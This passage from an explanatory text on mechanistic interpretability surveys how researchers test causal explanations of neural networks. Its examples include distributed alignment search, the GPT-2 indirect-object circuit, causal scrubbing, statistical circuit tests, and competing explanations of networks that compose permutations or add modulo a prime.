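If the rows of a matrix *R* are the *k* directions, and *h* stands for the activations, the replacement in step 3 is:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One hypothesis was that the first layer works out whether each pair matches. The search found directions that supported this hypothesis with up to 100 per cent accuracy, while a brute-force search that could only assign variables to groups of whole neurons reached 60. A rival hypothesis, that the network only carries the identity of the first object forward, reached at most 55 per cent at any layer, compared with 50 for guessing. These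 figures come from the same examples that the search used to find the directions, so they may be slightly too high.

A search this flexible can also find matches that mean very little. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, it failed on small ones but began to succeed when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a big random network contains more to search through. Researchers have also proved that a match can become almost meaningless if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated.

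### Four explanations of a price check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, which was large for this kind of work at the time. They told Alpaca to say yes if an item's price was between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. They wrote down four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and used a version of the search that also learns how many directions each variable needs.

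| What the model is supposed to work out internally | Best accuracy | Approximate accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, kept together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

It's easy to construct a swap for which these explanations predict different outputs. Suppose the base input has a price of $1 and limits of $2 and $5, so the answer is no, and the source input has a price of $6 and limits of $5 and $8. If the swapped activations hold the result of the lower-limit check, the base run proceeds as if $1 had passed that check. Since $1 is also below $5, the model should output yes. If the activations hold the midpoint or the pair of limits, $1 is still far too low, and the model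 should output no.

The raw scores understate the gap between the explanations. With only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis often predicts the right one, so a score of 0.70 is much less impressive than it sounds. The two limit-checking models score about 0.4 above random directions, while the other two score only about 0.1 above them.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the directions worked in new settings. They found directions for the lower-limit check with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, and those directions worked just as well for $2.51 and $5.51. For the model with both checks, accuracy fell only slightly when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. These tests matter more than the original scores because the search scored as much as 69 per cent on an untrained network of the same design, but its score there fell to zero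 in every new setting.

The result favours one family of explanations over two specific rivals, but it doesn't exclude a fifth that nobody wrote down. Wu and colleagues say that even a description with a perfect score would be "perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score is also inconclusive, because the search only considers linear directions and could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way.

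### When are two hypotheses really one?

The two best explanations of the price check can both be true. A model that checks both limits also checks the lower one, so the first row of the table is a less detailed version of the second. It's worth checking that two hypotheses can't both be true before looking for an experiment to separate them.

Some hypotheses differ only in notation. If one researcher says that a unit holds *x* + *y*, and another says that it holds twice that amount and the network later halves it, both will predict the same answer for every swap.

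Other hypotheses describe the same process at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues compare this with describing a computer either as hardware changing bits of memory or as the program instructions that the hardware carries out. Both descriptions can be exactly right. A researcher can simplify the detailed description by ignoring some variables, combining others, and treating several values of a variable as the same. Treating values as the same can improve an explanation. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it's misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

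Two hypotheses are harder to separate when they differ but predict the same result for every swap that anyone has tried. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when they searched within those directions, they could split them almost perfectly into one part for each word. The directions stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. Only the finer experiment could show this, because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The same check on the network that compared pairs of objects found no such split, so that network seems to store the result of the comparison.

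Two hypotheses can also both be partly right. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They used distributed alignment search at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find *x*, *y* and *z* separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, *x* + *y* did better than *y* + *z* or *x* + *z*, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so at *y* it has access to *x* but not *z*. But *x* + *y* was still only partly accurate, and the change from one stage to the next was gradual. Hypothesis A therefore describes the middle layers better than hypothesis B, but neither describes them fully.

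The hypothesis that the activations hold *x* + *y* + *z* did score 100 per cent at every layer, even the early ones, where the network hasn't added anything yet. If a researcher swaps everything the answer depends on, the network gives the source input's answer whether or not it has computed the total. A hypothesis can therefore get a perfect score while specifying almost nothing about how the network computes the answer. To address this, Pîslar and colleagues also measure strength, which is the number of inputs accounted for by a hypothesis with some internal structure. They also let different inputs have different explanations and leave some inputs unexplained. For any required level of accuracy, these combined models explained more inputs than a single model could.

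In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what it is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour under study, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, the two results should be equally likely, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same network are always more similar, the score is 0.

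Sun and Toneva first tested this measure on networks they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Scores between a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01, while scores within the sorting group averaged 0.43, so the measure picked up the broad similarity between the sorting methods as well as the differences. They also used a sentence-completion task where earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models use different circuits. Scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and scores between them averaged 0.13. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and they aren't sure why.

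If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. For the sentence-completion task, though, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit studies to know which parts they could safely change, and few such studies exist for much larger models. Whether two networks count as working in the same way also depends on how detailed the explanation is. If it covers only a network's answers, all networks with the same answers are equivalent, but if it specifies every weight, almost no two networks are.

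## How is an explanation of a whole behaviour tested?

A successful swap shows that one part of a network carries one piece of information, but not whether other parts also contribute to the behaviour. Researchers who say they have found the circuit for a behaviour are also claiming that the rest of the network doesn't matter for it. To test that, they have to interfere with the parts outside the circuit as well as those inside it.

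### Four requirements for a circuit

| Requirement | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and leaves the rest | The behaviour fails |
| Completeness | Ablates the same parts of the circuit twice, once in the circuit alone and once in the whole network | Both do equally well or badly |
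| Minimality | Ablates one part of the circuit, after removing any substitutes for it | The behaviour changes |

Completeness and minimality deal with redundancy. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, illustrate them with a network that contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one does. A researcher who has found only the first circuit will see it pass the sufficiency test. But if they ablate that circuit, nothing is left of their explanation, while the network carries on using the second one. The explanation is therefore incomplete. In symbols, completeness requires that

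$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

where *M* is the whole network, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, *K* is any set of parts of the circuit, and *F* is the average score on the task. If *K* is empty, this is the sufficiency test. If *K* is the entire circuit, it is the necessity test, since the network without the circuit should then do no better than a network with everything ablated.

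If two circuits can each produce the behaviour alone, an explanation that includes both would be complete and minimal, even though ablating any single part would have no effect. The researcher has to remove one circuit before testing whether the parts of the other matter.

Before testing a circuit, researchers have to decide which parts might belong to it. One common method is to patch one activation at a time from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, into a corrupted prompt, which doesn't, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Asiaee writes this patching score as:

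$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here *g* is a measure of the behaviour. If *g* were 3.5 on the clean run, 0.5 on the corrupted run and 2.75 on the patched run, the activation would recover 2.25 / 3, or 75 per cent. Asiaee treats scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, which makes averages easier to handle but hides parts that work against the behaviour.

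### The circuit that finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small predicts the last word of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the word that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

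They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is GPT-2's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes what one attention head sends to chosen later parts while leaving its other connections alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. After finding the heads that most affected the output directly, they looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

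| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | Do the same job using the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
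| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or its position, and found that they mainly pass on the position. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, almost nothing changed. When they altered the position information instead, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

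When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads unexpectedly took over. They suspect that GPT-2 learned this because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. They also guess that the negative name movers limit the penalty when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, but they tested neither idea.

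With every other head ablated, the circuit kept a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87 per cent of the original. Wang and colleagues call this test of sufficiency faithfulness. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better on it, with a gap from the full model of 0.1 instead of 0.46, even though it is a less complete explanation.

Wang and colleagues couldn't check completeness exhaustively, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when they removed heads at random or removed a whole group. It did badly when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to the set they removed. For some sets, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them. To test minimality, they found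 a set of other heads to remove before each head, so that removing the head as well changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 finds the answer by selecting the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name more likely rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence wasn't itself the problem. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's account didn't cover.

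A larger omission is the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in all the main experiments. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The 87 per cent is therefore the result for 26 heads together with all the MLPs, whose contribution nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues also couldn't say why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads, which researchers knew for a different function, come to pass on a position. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a few heads that directly affected the output, but not all of these attended to the two names.

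### What to put in place of an activation

All these results depend on what researchers put in place of the activations they remove.

| Method | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero is arbitrary, and later parts may rely on the activation's usual level |
| Mean ablation | An average over chosen inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs, and it keeps whatever the inputs have in common |
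| Resample ablation | The activation from a randomly chosen input | It can't remove information that all the available inputs share |
| Patching between paired prompts | The activation from a matched prompt | It can't remove information that the two prompts share |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with averages instead. They took these averages over sentences with three different names to remove the information that a name was repeated. The task's own sentences all repeat a name, so their averages could still indicate a repeat. They also averaged only over sentences from the same template, which preserves the grammar.

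Replacing an activation with its average can still mislead. In Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, the neuron that takes opposite signs for double and single quotes could average out near zero, which would be a normal value for neither. Resampling avoids this by using an activation that a real input produced, so the value stays in its usual range but loses its connection with the current input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues that this is the right way to test a claim that some part doesn't matter, because the claim is usually that the part carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without it.

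Paired prompts allow a narrower test. Suppose a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes the need for a number above 73 and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a researcher can look specifically for the parts of the network that carry the starting year.

The narrowness can also hide a step in the computation. Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits tracks whether a Python variable called `current` is a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they begin with `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Later, the model has to choose between `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. In the circuit, an attention head first copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the variable's type. When `current` appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve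 the type.

Patching the copied name from one prompt into the other has no effect, because both prompts have the same name. The experiment would detect the retrieval of the type but miss the copying of the name, which the model needs to locate the type. Resampling from other examples of the task wouldn't help, since they all use `current`. The researcher needs prompts with different variable names, or an average over ordinary code, which contains many names. Gao and colleagues' circuits come from ablations that use this kind of average.

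Zeller's searches through a compiler's memory had the same limitation. With a network, researchers can write as many pairs as they like, so they can test for the type with one pair and the name with another. But they won't think to vary the name unless they already suspect that it matters.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. It makes as many swaps as possible, but only ones that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right. The interchange interventions described earlier instead use swaps that should change the output in a particular way.

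Redwood Research explains it with a network that receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B represents whether the second is, and a later activation D combines the two. The third number and a further activation, C, are irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

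1. The researcher draws the network's computation as one graph and the hypothesis as a simpler one, and states which activation corresponds to which variable.
2. The procedure picks an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output.
3. For an activation that the hypothesis calls relevant, it picks another input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
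4. For an activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, such as C, it uses the value from any random input.
5. It treats the inputs to each relevant activation in the same way. A should depend only on the first number, so A's other inputs can also come from elsewhere.
6. It computes the output from this mixture, repeats the process many times, and compares the average loss with the original model's.

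If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model should do as well as the original, even though its activations come from many different inputs. Redwood Research reports the result as the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The baseline is the loss when the model's outputs are paired at random with the right answers. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for the model, 1.2 for the baseline and 0.5 for the scrubbed model. The hypothesis then recovers (1.2 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 70 per cent. This doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the explanation is correct, because one wrong claim could cause the whole shortfall. The score is negative if the scrubbed model's loss is higher than the baseline.

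Redwood Research ran one of its tests on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers thought that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They also hypothesised how each check works. The score was 88 per cent when they specified only how the first two heads work, 84 per cent when they specified only the third, and 72 per cent when they specified all three. In that last case, a single output could combine activations from as many as 51 inputs.

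The score tends to fall as an explanation becomes more detailed, because the explanation then treats more things as irrelevant and so allows more swaps. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would allow no swaps and score 100 per cent. Two scores are therefore hard to compare unless the explanations are about equally detailed.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Vernon Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Durs", an induction head should help it predict "ley". The standard explanation is that the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever came after it. In a two-layer model, this explanation recovered only 35 per cent of the loss. Redwood Research then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three tokens in a row instead of one, to let it use more information from the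 first layer, and to give three first-layer heads special treatment. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from letting more information through, but the low first score showed that a widely accepted explanation had left a lot out.

A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the procedure can't distinguish which of them an activation represents, since both allow exactly the same swaps. If every test transcript in the data looked artificial and every real conversation looked natural, causal scrubbing couldn't show whether a model had detected a test or only artificial-looking text. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because resampling them may remove their harmful effect.

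Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of this work and the indirect-object paper, later wrote that the method is annoying to implement and that "it makes your explanations look bad", which he thinks happens because the explanations are bad. It gave mediocre results on the indirect-object circuit, and such results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. He still thinks its score is the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test. They disagree mostly about larger models, for which Shlegeris doubts anyone has produced a very faithful explanation.

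### Statistical tests of circuits

A figure like 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provide both comparisons. They developed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** On a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. They allow a margin of ten percentage points either side of one half.
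- **Independence:** After they ablate the circuit, the remaining network's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove connections from those paths.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from programs that researchers had compiled into transformer weights, so the right answer was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

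| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes, because the equivalence and independence tests treat the circuit as ideal unless the data give strong evidence against it. A bad circuit can pass if the test is too weak to detect the problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens.

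The two GPT-2 circuits nevertheless matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. For all four circuits from trained models, ablating the circuit did significantly more damage than ablating an equally large random selection from the rest of the network.

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads after removing others that might compensate, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place. A backup connection can therefore look essential in Wang's test but useless in Shi's.

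The type of ablation mattered here too. When Shi and colleagues used paired prompts to ablate the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

A separate problem is how far a score might change with more data. Asiaee's method for certified estimates gives a range that stays valid however often researchers check the results. For each possible value of the true average, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler does so. Researchers can also concentrate on cases where they expect failures, if they reweight the results to match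 the original mix of cases.

The guarantee still holds only for the chosen inputs and interventions. It is weaker than a compact proof, which uses an explanation to guarantee a model's performance without checking every input. The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin of error. In a test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The reduced network's output matched the original's in 99 per cent of tests when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, and in 69 per cent when the chance was one in two.

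Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the indirect-object task by copying their activations from clean prompts into runs on corrupted ones. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2 per cent of the behaviour, and 102 trials were enough to certify that the true average was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,875 under a simpler formula. But the three name movers alone recovered 96.4 per cent, and 110 trials were enough to certify the same minimum. On the clean prompt, these heads have already selected "Mary", so copying their activations brings back the answer regardless of how it was selected. Rival theories of how the name movers avoid "John" would therefore get the same certified score.

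## What happened when researchers gave rival explanations of the same network?

Most of the explanations so far had no published rival. But for two small tasks, different teams studied the same kind of network and reached conflicting conclusions about how it works. The tasks are combining permutations and adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both have so few possible inputs that researchers can run a network on all of them, so missing data can't explain the disagreements.

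### Permutations, cosets and matrices

The networks in the main dispute learned S5, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Three cards, for example, have six permutations, counting the one that leaves every card in place. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the same six, and for each permutation, one of the six undoes it. A collection that works like this is a group.

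Of the six permutations of three cards, two leave the third card in place, two move it to the first position, and two move it to the second. The two that leave it in place form a smaller group, called a subgroup, and each of the three pairs is a coset of that subgroup. All the permutations in a coset therefore send the third card to the same position.

A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For example, each permutation of three cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners, and a two-by-two matrix can describe each of these movements. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones.

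The networks receive two permutations, *x* and *y*, and give a score to each possible answer. The highest score should go to *xy*, the result of combining them. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The neuron's output raises or lowers each answer's score in proportion to a weight for that answer.

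### Does the network multiply matrices or use cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed the first explanation. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that studied Alpaca) summarises it as three steps. The network turns *x* and *y* into matrices, multiplies them to get the matrix for *xy*, and compares the product with every candidate answer *z*. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes *z* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result, a sum known as the trace. If *z* is the right answer, the two matrices cancel out and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle example, the right answer gives a trace of 2 and a wrong one gives 0 or −1.

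Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up exactly and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the numbers a neuron adds take only a few values, which correspond to the cosets of some subgroup. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. Sorting the permutations into cosets accounted for at least some of the variation in more than 99 per cent of the neurons, and for nearly all of it in most of them.

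Their explanation is easiest to follow in a single neuron. Suppose the neuron helps to check whether the combined permutation moves the card in position 1 to position 5. One permutation moves that card to some intermediate position, and the other then has to move it from there to position 5. The neuron assigns a number to each possibility:

| Intermediate position | Number if the card in position 1 goes here | Number if the card here goes to position 5 |
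|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the positions match. If the first permutation moves the card from position 1 to position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. Any other total means that the card ends up somewhere else. The ReLU function sets negative totals to zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can activate for them. When either neuron is active, its weights favour answers that don't move the card from position 1 to position 5. The network can identify any permutation by determining which of the 25 combinations of starting and finishing positions hold.

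Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset explanation just as well. For example, the network's scores rise and fall with the traces, but so does the number of cosets that two permutations share. They found no sign that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one.

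### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by interfering with the network, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the total goes back to 0 when it reaches 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and zero on its own, so a network can't use cosets to narrow down the answer.

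| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights that process the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

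Each intervention had an effect in the same direction on the new networks as on the earlier ones. Noise hurt the new networks more, probably because they had less training. The opposite effects could have refuted the coset explanation, but the observed effects were only weak evidence for it, because a network that works differently shows them too.

The absolute-value result had looked like the most distinctive evidence for cosets. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the S5 networks' loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion, which they called a very strange property that the matrix explanation didn't predict. But the matrix explanation left open how the ReLU functions do the multiplication, so it made no prediction that the result could contradict. Wu and colleagues found a more ordinary reason. ReLU can be written as

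$$\text{ReLU}(t) = \frac{t + |t|}{2}$$

and the *t*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with |*t*| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

Ablation couldn't distinguish between the explanations either. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing every neuron without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. But in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons fitted both the coset pattern and the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, so removing the neurons that fitted one pattern would also remove those that fitted the other.

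### The structure that both teams missed

Both earlier teams were right about individual neurons, but Wu and colleagues argue that neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrix explanation treated the most important step as a black box. The coset explanation required certain numbers to cancel, but many sets of numbers would cancel, including some that would make the network perform badly. It also didn't mention the bias, a large fixed amount that the network adds to each answer's score.

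The triangle can illustrate their new explanation. Choose two of its corners, *b* and *b*′, and a direction, *a*, along which to measure height. A neuron compares the height of the corner that *x* moves to *b* with the height of the corner to which *y* moves *b*′. If these are the same corner, then doing *y* followed by *x* moves *b*′ to *b*, and the neuron stays at zero. If the first corner is higher, the neuron becomes active and lowers the score of any answer that moves *b*′ to *b*. The network does this for every pair of corners:

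$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\big)\;\text{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\big]$$

Here *ρ*(*x*) is the matrix for *x*. Each height depends only on where a permutation moves one corner, which is why the cosets appear. The matrices appear because they describe those movements, even though the network doesn't need to multiply *ρ*(*x*) by *ρ*(*y*).

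If the corners have heights of 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two of the wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. Compared with the right answer, every wrong answer moves at least one corner upwards, and each upward move lowers the score. All 36 possible pairs of inputs give the same six scores. For S5, the simplest version has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions instead of three corners, and at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points.

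The direction *a* is the same for every neuron in the circuit, which neither earlier team had noticed. This shared direction is why the scores follow the same pattern for every input. The new explanation also showed why networks in the original results learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a circuit for the more common representation needs as few as 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

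### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs, a method they took from work by Gross and colleagues (2024) on a task called max-of-four. The simplest way to prove how accurate an S5 network is would be to run it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. That requires no understanding of the network, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, using values taken from the real network.
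2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

If *f* gives the real network's scores and *f̃* gives the idealised network's, the two quantities are:

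$$\text{margin} = \tilde f(xy) - \max_{z \neq xy} \tilde f(z)$$

$$\text{distance} = \max_{z \neq xy} \big|\tilde f(z) - f(z)\big| + \tilde f(xy) - f(xy)$$

Suppose the idealised margin is 1.5. If the real network scores the right answer at most 0.4 lower, and every wrong answer at most 0.6 higher, the right answer still wins by at least 0.5. If those limits were 0.8 and 0.9, they would add up to more than the margin, so the method couldn't count the pair, even though the network might still get it right.

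A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because step 3 measures how much the idealised network differs from the real one. Done the obvious way, steps 2 and 3 would each be no faster than testing every pair, so both need a shortcut. For step 2, the new explanation implies that the idealised network has the same margin for every input, so one run is enough to find it. For step 3, Wu and colleagues use an inequality that limits the gap for all the answers at once, based on how much the two networks' weights and neuron outputs differ, instead of comparing every answer's score. The time for the whole proof grows with the square of the number of permutations, compared with the cube for testing every pair.

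Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S5:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. In the 45 networks that didn't fit, either the direction *a* varied between neurons or some of the pairs were missing. Those 45 contributed almost nothing to the average, since the other 55 per cent of networks averaged 91.7 per cent, and 55 per cent of 91.7 is 50.4.

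The 91.7 per cent figure needs some caution, because the team found the misfits by looking for what was wrong with the networks that had poor guarantees. Still, anyone can check a network's weights for the two defects. The networks in which *a* varied also had higher losses and larger weights, so they may have learned a worse solution. The failed proofs revealed networks that the researchers didn't yet understand, which Stander and colleagues' interventions hadn't done.

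The coset explanation's score of zero doesn't refute it. The networks do have the coset pattern, and an idealised network built from it had a positive margin. But the explanation left so much unspecified that the possible difference between the idealised network and the real one was always larger than that margin. Wu and colleagues also had to decide how to turn someone else's informal explanation into a proof, and they say they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. To give the explanation a fair chance, they trained networks without the bias it had left out, but the guarantee was still zero.

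A high guarantee shows only that the idealised network is close enough to the real one to account for its answers. A different explanation might account for them equally well.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The second dispute is about addition modulo 59. Networks trained on this task often place the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle, and researchers had already found a network that used such a circle to add angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm, because it works like moving three hours on from ten o'clock. The paper reports that some networks use a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

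The Clock algorithm has to multiply. A network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and combining two angles requires products of these:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

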